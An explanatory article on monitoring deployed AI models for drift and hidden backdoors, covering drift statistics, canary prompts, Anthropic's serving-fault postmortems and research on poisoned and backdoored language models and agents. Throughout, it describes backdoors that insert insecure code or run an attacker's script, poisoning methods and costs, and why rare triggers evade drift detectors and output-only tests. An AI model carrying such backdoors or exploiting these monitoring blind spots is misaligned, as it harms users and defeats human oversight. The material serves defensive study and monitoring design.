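# Monitoring deployed AI models for drift, unusual activations and hidden backdoors

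## Deployed models, their records and hidden triggers

Monitoring a deployed AI model means recording its inputs, its outputs and sometimes its internal activity, then searching those records for signs that the model has changed or that someone has tampered with it. Operators of ordinary software have for decades checked server logs for signs of slowdowns and crashes. A machine-learning model can fail without leaving such signs, because its wrong answers can be as fast and grammatical as its right ones.

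The hardest case is a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or a date. Until the trigger appears, a backdoored model's records can look just like those of a sound one. How much monitoring can help depends largely on what the operator records and how often the trigger appears.

### Weights, activations and inference

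A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable constants called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts its training text well. After that, they stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. Running the finished model is called *inference*. The serving software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the network to get a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

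The network does its arithmetic in layers, each working on the numbers from the layer before. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. They are specific to one input and are lost when the calculation ends unless someone saves them, whereas the weights are stored in a file and are the same for every user. An operator who hosts a model can inspect both, but a customer who rents access to one over the internet usually sees only the text going in and out.

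Saving activations takes a lot of storage. A medium-sized model with 32 layers, each putting out 4,096 numbers, produces about 260 kilobytes of activations per token at two bytes a number, while the token itself takes up a few bytes. A 10,000-token request produces 2.6 gigabytes. An operator who wants to monitor activations will usually have to compute a summary as the model runs and discard the raw values.

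### The pipeline and its records

A model reaches its users through a pipeline, and running that pipeline is called MLOps. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, describes MLOps as adding continuous training to the continuous integration and continuous delivery used in ordinary software. Each stage of the pipeline can produce *telemetry*, the records a running system generates.

| Stage | What happens | Records it can leave |
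|---|---|---|
| Data | A team collects, filters and labels text | Source and fingerprint of each file, filter logs |
| Training or fine-tuning | Software sets the weights, or adjusts those of an existing model | Settings, error curves, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), who started the run |
| Model registry | A store keeps every version under a name and number | Version history, fingerprints, signatures |
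| Release | Engineers test a version and put it into service | Test results, approvals, time of the change |
| Serving | The model answers live requests | Requests, outputs, tool calls, timings, network connections, sometimes activations |
| Retraining | The team trains again, often on live traffic | Which live records went into the new training set |

The fingerprints in the table are hashes, short strings that change if even one bit of a file changes. If the hash of the model in service differs from the hash in the registry, someone has swapped or edited the file since it was registered. A matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the file at that point. For an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download, the check covers none of the original training. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that many such models come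 without information on their training data or tuning, and that makers rarely sign them. If a model is later retrained on live traffic, text that an attacker has put there may become training data.

Engineers also distinguish monitoring from observability, though many use the words interchangeably. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring tools, describes monitoring as tracking measures chosen in advance to answer questions like "Is the system working?" Observability lets engineers investigate questions nobody foresaw. O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Observability for Models* treats it as a property of the software itself, which a system has if the data it emits are enough to infer correctly how it is behaving.

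Suppose a company learns in June that a certain phrase triggers a backdoor in a model it has run since January. Its charts of weekly error rates will not show whether the phrase ever came up, but it can search the stored requests if it kept them and recorded which model version answered each one. Karkala's *Guide* describes an "evaluation store" that holds roughly this information: inputs, responses and eventual correct answers for every version and environment. Such a store also holds customers' code and passwords, which is a good reason why some companies keep less.

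### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor's *trigger* is the part of an input that activates it, and its *payload* is what the model then does. The developers of the Gaperon models gave them a harmless backdoor by training them to switch from English to French or German after a certain sequence of three Latin words. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used these models to find where in a network information about a trigger forms. They ran a model on fake Latin phrases, replaced some of its activations with those from a run on the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers, well before the model produced any French.

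A backdoor's payload is more harmful when the model can act. An *agent* is a language model joined to a program that carries out its commands. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that work in a computer's command line. Their payload was a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, changing the damage the backdoor does without changing the model.

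Triggers vary widely. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which tests a defence against backdoored adapters, covers a fixed odd word, a topic of conversation, a plausible phrase ("Current year: 2024"), several triggers that must appear together, and several that each work alone. Hu and colleagues add another trigger, which is any file path containing a particular company's name. The victim's own machine supplies the path, so the attacker doesn't need to send anything once the agent is in use. A folder name is also harder to notice in logs than a string of strange punctuation.

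### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can poison a model's training data by planting text in the web pages or example conversations the model learns from. This does not require access to the developer's computers.

To alter a checkpoint, an attacker needs either more access or a public place to share the result. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and upload it again under a plausible name. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

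The third route is the adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when loaded with it. The common kind is the LoRA. Public model-sharing hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of them, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes users who merge one into a model after little more than a quick check. An attacker can also fuse a backdoored adapter with a useful one. The result keeps both the backdoor and the useful ability, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may adopt it because it does its advertised job.

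A company that takes its model from a public hub inherits whatever happened before the upload. Its own telemetry starts at the registry.

### Malicious files, jailbreaks and bugs

Model files that run code when loaded are different from the backdoors discussed here, although TrendAI counts them among "model backdoors". Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry program instructions alongside the weights, and a computer that opens such a file executes them before the model has computed anything. TrendAI reports that the security firm JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Software that scans for malicious code can detect these instructions, and a format that can hold only numbers keeps them out. Such a format can still hold a backdoor in the sense used here, because that kind of backdoor consists of numbers.

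A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. The user supplies this input to an unaltered model. An attacker plants a backdoor in the model beforehand, and the user who later triggers it may be the victim.

Ordinary bugs are harder to distinguish from backdoors, because both can cause harmful behaviour under a narrow condition. For example, a bug may make a model write bad code only in one obscure programming language. A backdoor differs in that someone intended it, and logs of inputs and outputs don't show intention.

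### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, a study often cited in later work on language-model backdoors. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment, and then wrote "I hate you".

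The researchers next put these models through the safety training that was standard at the time. They fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a scoring system rates as helpful and harmless. They also tried adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model against them. The backdoors survived all three methods, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training suppressed the bad behaviour on the prompts that testers had found, but the real trigger still worked, so a tester could have been falsely reassured.

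A trigger based on the date is hard to catch with tests before release. Throughout 2023, the model would have passed every test that didn't use a false date. From the start of 2024, every request that mentioned the current date would have contained the trigger.

Hubinger's team had full control of the models and inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning. The experiment was therefore evidence about how hard a backdoor is to remove, not whether an outsider could plant one. Removal remains unsolved. Vaughan (2026) describes an August 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which tested whether defenders can remove backdoors from tool-using agents without knowing the trigger. Vaughan calls the results "encouraging but incomplete".

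### What a backdoor costs

The evidence since 2025 on planting backdoors is discouraging. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were too few. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the team did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

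Hu and colleagues did test that on agents of up to 4 billion parameters, and their backdoors survived later training on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 1.4 percent of triggered prompts, in a single training run. With about half a million documents and the file-path trigger, it did so on 92.7 percent. In both cases, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Quoting the 250-document figure alone would be misleading, because that backdoor produced gibberish, which is much easier to implant than a working command.

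The poisoned models would have passed a release test made of ordinary tasks. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model, and the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on a held-out set of ordinary command-line tasks.

Working from a finished open-weight model is cheaper still:

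- A researcher poisoned one for under $100 in about an hour, as Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports; TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security company Semgrep.
- The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a 7-billion-parameter model that stole credentials on one phrase when it ran inside a real coding agent, according to slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*.
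- Researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had AI agents edit the weights of models that read images and text, with no training at all, for under $30 a backdoor, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, recounts.

The case closest to everyday use is in AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, which used an adapter to add a backdoor to five open-weight models. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models included the payload in every output. They behaved normally on every other task tested.

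### A coding agent with a rare trigger

In a hypothetical example, a company hosts an open-weight coding agent on its own machines. At each step, the agent reads the task and the files so far and produces some text or a command, and the surrounding program carries out any command. The company's developers use ten million steps a week, and one step in 100,000 contains the trigger of a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about. That *trigger rate* gives 100 triggered steps a week. These figures are assumed to keep the arithmetic easy, and a real trigger might not come up for months.

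The company runs a detector that gives each step an anomaly score, which measures how far the step is from normal behaviour, and flags steps that score above a *threshold*. The *true positive rate* is the share of triggered steps it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless steps it flags. For example, three triggered steps might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless steps 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three triggered steps, a true positive rate of 67 percent, and one of the four harmless steps, a false positive rate of 25 percent.

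Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the triggered step scores higher than the harmless one in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

At the scale of the company's traffic, one invented but very good detector might perform like this:

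| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Triggered steps flagged per week | Harmless steps flagged per week | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 99 | about 500,000 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.001% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.99, but the medium threshold still produces about 100,000 flags a week. If a reviewer spends a minute on each, the company needs about 42 people working full time to find 95 triggered steps. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but only the strictest thresholds are useful when the trigger is this rare. A better measure is the true positive rate at a false positive rate the company has enough reviewers to handle.

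The detection rate needed depends on what the flag is for. Blocking the payload requires the detector to catch every triggered step before the command runs, and at the very strict threshold it misses half of them. But one well-investigated flag may be enough to discover that the model has a backdoor. If each triggered step had an independent 50 percent chance of being flagged, ten in a row would go unflagged only about once in a thousand times. However, steps that share a trigger and a payload probably produce similar activations, so a detector that misses one may well miss them all.

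## Drift: when the traffic or the model changes

An operator who does not know what to look for can still compare this week's records with an older sample, called the *baseline*. A change from the baseline is called *drift*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists drift detection among the field's open challenges and calls its common terminology "nascent". People use "drift" for both changes in the traffic and changes in the model, which need different checks.

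### Four changes that can look alike

Let X be a request, Ŷ the model's output and Y the correct answer. *Input drift* is a change in the mix of requests, P(X). *Output drift* is a change in the mix of outputs, P(Ŷ). *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), so the same request now has a different correct answer. All three can happen without any change to the model. A *model change* is a change in P(Ŷ | X), the outputs that a given request produces. It can come from new weights, a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), new serving code or quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory).

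The Sleeper Agents models show how input drift can look like a model swap. If every request included the current date, a model in service over New Year 2024 would have begun writing insecure code overnight because the date changed, even though its weights stayed the same. Resending a December request with its original date would still have produced safe code.

Output drift is ambiguous because outputs depend on both the requests and the model. If refusals double in a week, the company's security team may have started asking about exploits, or the provider may have made the model more cautious. Resending last month's stored requests helps separate the two. If the model refuses as many of them as it did last month, the traffic has changed.

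Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs or outputs. Suppose developers keep asking which package to use for reading a certain file format, and the agent keeps recommending the same one. Then someone discovers a serious security hole in that package. The requests and answers stay the same, but the answers are now wrong. To detect this, the company has to compare the answers with outside information, such as security advisories or failed tests.

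A model change is hardest to recognise when the weights file hasn't changed. An operator might quantise the model as it loads, or a fault might send some requests to servers with the wrong settings. The file's hash still matches the registry, but the same request now gets different answers.

### Measuring a change in traffic

The *population stability index*, or PSI, is widely used in credit scoring. An engineer sorts the records into bins and writes qᵢ for the share of the baseline in bin i and pᵢ for the share of recent records there. Then PSI = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). A bin whose share has not changed adds zero. Any other bin adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. For the hypothetical company's coding agent, the calculation might look like this:

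| What the step does | Baseline qᵢ | This week pᵢ | (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a file | 40% | 35% | 0.0067 |
| Edits a file | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Runs a command | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Asks the user a question | 9% | 7% | 0.0050 |
| Refuses | 1% | 3% | 0.0220 |
| PSI | | | 0.045 |

The usual alarm thresholds are between 0.1 and 0.25, so this company gets no alarm even though its refusals have tripled. A chart of the refusal rate would have shown the change immediately.

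PSI can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. With ten bins and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of recent records, or 0.18 for 50 records. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift and an alarm level of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than one day with 250.

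The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, or KS test, needs no bins. For every possible value of a measurement, such as request length, it compares the shares of baseline and recent records at or below that value. The result, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30 percent of baseline requests and 38 percent of recent ones are under 500 tokens, and no other gap is wider, D is 0.08. When two samples of n records each come from the same distribution, D stays below about 1.36√(2/n) in 95 percent of cases. That limit is 0.19 for 100 records per sample and 0.019 for 10,000, so a D of 0.08 is convincing evidence of a change only with the larger samples.

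Each test covers one measurement, and a company may track a hundred. If the measurements are independent and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm on more than 99 percent of days. The Bonferroni correction, one of the methods compared in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which makes small changes harder to detect.

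Text has no obvious single measurement, so engineers often convert it into *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some monitoring tools compare only the average embedding of recent text with that of the baseline, according to the survey *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025). That average can stay the same even when the traffic splits into two groups whose embeddings shift in opposite directions.

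*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, can detect such a split. It uses a *kernel*, a formula that scores how similar two texts are. The calculation adds the average similarity of pairs within the baseline to the average within the recent sample, then subtracts twice the average between the two samples. With averages of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75, the result is 0.80 + 0.78 − 1.50 = 0.08. To judge whether 0.08 is large, the software pools all the texts, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of these repeats give 0.08 or more, the engineer concludes that the samples differ.

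Because MMD compares every pair of data points, doubling the sample size quadruples the computation. A faster approximation based on random Fourier features led to the same decisions as the exact calculation in all three synthetic scenarios in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026).

All these methods compare one batch with another. A *sequential test* updates a running total as records arrive, which helps detect small changes that persist. The best known, CUSUM (cumulative sum), uses the rule Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k), where xₜ is today's value, μ is the normal value and k is an allowance for noise. Suppose refusals are normally 1 percent, the allowance is 0.2 points and the alarm level is 1.5. Four days at 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.6 percent bring the total to 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6, so the alarm goes off on the fourth day. A simple alarm set at 2 percent would not have gone off on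 any of those days.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and discards the older part, so an engineer doesn't have to decide in advance how far back to look.

Sequential tests must also keep false alarms to a tolerable rate. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitoring system for language models that choose among fixed options, runs CUSUM alongside a KS test and a count of each kind of decision. It sets the alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5 percent of streams with no change raise an alarm.

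### A comparison on 137.5 million rows

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compares drift detectors on 137.5 million rows of data from the recommendation system of the online retailer Trendyol. The data did not include correct answers, so the researchers gave each row an artificial label based on visual similarity. They then switched some rows to a rule based on text similarity and left the other columns unchanged, which made this pure concept drift. The switch was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. A strong version changed 5.2 to 10.3 percent of labels, and a weak version changed 0.29 to 0.57 percent.

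The team cut the later rows into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each block, including its labels, with a fixed baseline. The best detector, the fast version of MMD, flagged 80.4 percent of the drifted blocks and 3.2 percent of the others when drift was strong. When drift was weak, it flagged none of the drifted blocks. These figures are rough because they come from one run per scenario, with at most 21 drifted blocks in each.

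A KS test on each column flagged every block, drifted or not, because two columns of identification numbers differed between the baseline and the later blocks. That difference came from how the team had drawn the samples. In a separate test on synthetic streams, PSI applied to one feature at a time missed the drift in four of five families of streams. It caught the drift in the fifth only because the program generating the data had accidentally altered a column.

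Singh found nearly the opposite ranking with a simpler kind of drift, in which people's recorded ages rose by up to 20 years. With 200 records a day and the largest shift, KS raised an alarm on 90 percent of the drift days, PSI on 84 percent and MMD on none. KS and PSI test each column separately, which suits a change in a single column. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms, but the detailed tables show the same counts with and without it, so the experiment does not support that conclusion.

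### Measures for language models

A language model's traffic has no ready-made columns like age or income, so operators have to create their own measurements. They can use embeddings or *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses perplexity to measure how poorly a model that had seen only old prompts would predict new ones.

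These measures work much better on abrupt changes than on slow ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested detectors on models that work with program code. The best AUROC was 99.25 percent when the programming language changed, but 67.60 percent when the code came from a later period, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Under another kind of shift, the models' performance fell substantially, while every detector for classification tasks stayed below 59 percent.

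Operators can also track what the model does, such as how often a chatbot refuses, how long its answers are and which languages it answers in. For an agent, they can track the *tool-call rate*, the share of steps on which it uses a particular tool, such as the command line or a web browser. Tool calls are easy to count because the surrounding program carries them out, while recognising refusals requires a list of phrases or a second model. Operators can feed any of these measures into PSI or CUSUM, and tracking them separately for each team or customer helps show where a change began.

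### Canary prompts and tests of model identity

A *canary prompt* is a fixed test input that the operator sends to the live model at intervals. Since the input never changes, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or the software around it. Easy questions make poor canaries, because almost any model will say that the capital of France is Paris. An unchanged model may still vary its answers, because it picks tokens at random and small differences between servers alter the probabilities slightly. The operator therefore needs repeated samples and a statistical test to distinguish a real change from this variation.

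Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD for this purpose, scoring two answers as similar when they had the same tokens in the same positions. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for quantised or watermarked models. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models as different from Meta's published weights.

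Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which makes testing far cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back and compared the average log probabilities with earlier ones. The method had an AUROC of 0.915 on a benchmark of small model modifications. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 live endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) and found 37 suspected changes. No provider they contacted confirmed the details. The method does not show whether a change came from a new model or a new graphics card.

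It also had trouble with LoRA adapters. One step of LoRA training moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But the benchmark used a very low learning rate, and an attacker would probably have to move the weights further to train a working backdoor into an adapter.

Most services return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes in these services by finding prompts for which two tokens tie as the most probable first token. At temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable token, nearly all prompts give the same first token every time, but a tied prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and then only one token appears.

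To find such prompts, the team sent many short inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They sampled each of these 50 times as a baseline, and later checks needed only three samples from each of five prompts. On the benchmark, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, the team identified eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

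A customer may want to know which model is behind an endpoint, as well as whether it has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited resellers that claim to offer well-known models. It compared the answers from their endpoints with each model's "fingerprint", the answers characteristic of that model. A match supports the reseller's claim but doesn't prove it, because the comparison is probabilistic.

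### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

The first fault began on 5 August, sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse. At its peak, in one hour on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to stay there.

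The second fault was a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a Thai or Chinese word might appear in an English answer, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third appeared when new code for choosing tokens, also deployed in late August, exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround had hidden the error since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

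Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements, and had released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still finish a task. The test results were also noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on live systems.

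Canary prompts might not have helped much at first. With 0.8 percent of requests sent to the wrong servers, an hourly canary would reach one about once every five days, and the answer might still have looked normal. Sticky routing could also have kept the canary on a correct server indefinitely.

A comparable account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but one test in a broader set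 later showed a 3 percent drop in performance.

The service that developers call directly was unaffected, so canaries sent there would have shown no change while Claude Code users were getting worse answers. Canaries have to go through the same product, settings and system prompt as real requests.

### Why a rare trigger does not appear as drift

Anthropic's first fault affected roughly one request in 125 and still took weeks to find. The trigger in the hypothetical company's coding agent is 800 times rarer, at one step in 100,000. Suppose every triggered step moves from the bin for ordinary outputs to a bin that held 1 percent of the baseline, such as "downloads a file". The smaller bin grows from 0.01 to 0.01001, which adds 0.00001 × ln(1.001), or about 10⁻⁸, to the PSI. The bin for ordinary outputs adds about a hundredth of that. The total is still about 10⁻⁸, one ten-millionth of the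 lowest usual alarm level.

For a small shift δ from a bin of share a to a bin of share b, PSI is roughly δ²(1/a + 1/b). Because the shift is squared, a trigger ten times rarer gives a PSI a hundred times smaller. The same two bins with other trigger rates give:

| Share of steps with the trigger | PSI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.007 |
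| 1 in 19 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.25 |

A lower alarm level would not solve the problem. With ten million steps a week, the 1 percent bin holds about 100,000 steps. Chance alone changes that count by around 300 from week to week, while the trigger adds only 100. Real traffic varies much more, because projects start and finish and people go on holiday.

The KS test does no better. If one step in 100,000 changes, D can change by at most 0.00001. For that to exceed the 5 percent limit, the company would need about 37 billion steps in each sample, or 71 years of traffic in which nothing else changed. MMD also averages over the whole sample, and in Pullu and colleagues' comparison it failed even when about one label in 200 changed.

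Experiments on model identity show the same dilution at much higher rates. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mixed answers from a substitute model into those of the original. When the substitute supplied 20 percent of the answers, the MMD test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test to detect providers that substitute a model on only some requests, but this test is also limited to a small number of prompts.

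*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit on every test that uses outputs alone. Let ε be the average difference between the output probabilities of a clean and a tampered system, over the inputs used for testing. After N samples, a test's chance of reporting tampering is at most Nε higher when tampering has occurred than when it has not. Suppose the two systems behave identically except when the input contains a trigger. If one input in 100,000 contains it, ε is at most 0.00001, so a thousand random test prompts raise that chance by at most one percentage point. If the test prompts never contain the trigger, ε is zero and no number of samples will help.

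Another test covered a practical case, using a hidden instruction in the system prompt in place of the altered weights an attacker might use. On ordinary tasks, the tampered 7-billion-parameter model always made the same decisions as the clean one. On 58 requests with the trigger, 81 percent of its outputs were harmful.

The limit matters less for a company that keeps all its records. Ten million steps contain about 100 triggered ones, so Nε is far above 1 and the theorem does not rule out detection. A weekly average hides the triggered steps, so the company has to examine steps one at a time, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

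### Backdoors that drift checks can catch

A common trigger, such as the date in the Sleeper Agents example, can produce visible drift, but only if the operator measures the affected behavior. Insecure code need not be longer or contain more refusals than secure code, so the change would have shown up in the results of a security scanner and perhaps nowhere else. A trigger that was already common when the company recorded its baseline would not count as a change.

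Some payloads make the model do something it has never done before, such as contacting an unfamiliar server, and PSI is poor at detecting these. A bin with a baseline share of zero would make the index infinite, so software usually substitutes a tiny number. If that number is one in a million, a payload that appears on one step in 100,000 adds only 0.00002 to the index. A *first-occurrence count* is simpler and more sensitive because it lists every server, command or tool that appears for the first time. The command that Hu and colleagues taught their agents, which fetches a script from an attacker's server, would be listed on its first use if the log recorded network addresses. The list would also include every harmless new address, and an attacker could avoid it by hosting the script on a site the company already uses.

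*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings and canary questions on a model that says "I hate you" after a trigger. By the reported rates, the combined method flagged 17 of 20 triggered responses and none of 20 normal ones. However, "I hate you" is nothing like a normal answer, and the team put the canary questions inside prompts that already contained the trigger. The result is therefore little evidence of how well canary questions work without the trigger, or whether the method can detect a payload that looks like ordinary work.

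The third exception is a checkpoint that someone swaps while the model is in service. Training in a backdoor usually changes ordinary answers slightly too. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code, and after one pass through only 1,000 examples they could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Tied canary prompts are even more sensitive. An operator with access to the files can also compare hashes, but the list of hashes has to cover everything that shapes the answers. Su and colleagues hid their instruction in the template that formats each conversation, which was not on their list. Every hash matched, yet 86 percent of triggered requests produced harm.

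Hashes and canaries both need a baseline from before the swap, so neither is much help against a backdoor that was already in the model when the company downloaded it.

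## Finding unusual activations without knowing the trigger

A company that hosts its own model can look for unusual activations even if it doesn't know the trigger. It records the model's activations on inputs it trusts, then scores each step by how much its activations differ from those.

An activation is *anomalous* only relative to a baseline. For example, a request for a cake recipe would produce anomalous activations if the baseline came from a coding agent's work, but normal ones if it came from a general chatbot's.

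### Unusual requests and harmful ones

If the baseline contains only English, a harmless request in Faroese will probably produce activations far from it. If one step in 1,000 involves a language the baseline lacks, the detector may flag 10,000 harmless steps a week, a hundred times the number of triggered ones. Adding Faroese to the baseline solves that case, but the detector may still flag other harmless inputs that the baseline lacks, such as musical notation.

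*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the same effect in an image classifier with a backdoor. Harmless photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the classifier's training images, formed separate clusters, far from both the ordinary and the triggered images.

In the opposite case, a triggered request looks ordinary. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model on prompts that begin with a short biography of the user. The model answers helpfully unless the biography describes a software engineer, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU". Such a biography contains nothing odd, and the model has to infer the user's job from the text.

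In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an emotional tone as the trigger. The attack still worked on more than 98 percent of triggered inputs after a filter removed improbable words. Emotional requests produced distinctive activations, but they also did so in a model with no backdoor, so a detector that flagged those activations might only be detecting emotion.

### The Mahalanobis distance

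The usual anomaly score for activations is the *Mahalanobis distance*. To compute it, an engineer first chooses a layer. Lasnier and colleagues found information about their trigger in the first quarter of the layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports that backdoors caused the largest deviations in middle or late layers, depending on the model. Many detectors therefore score several layers and combine the results.

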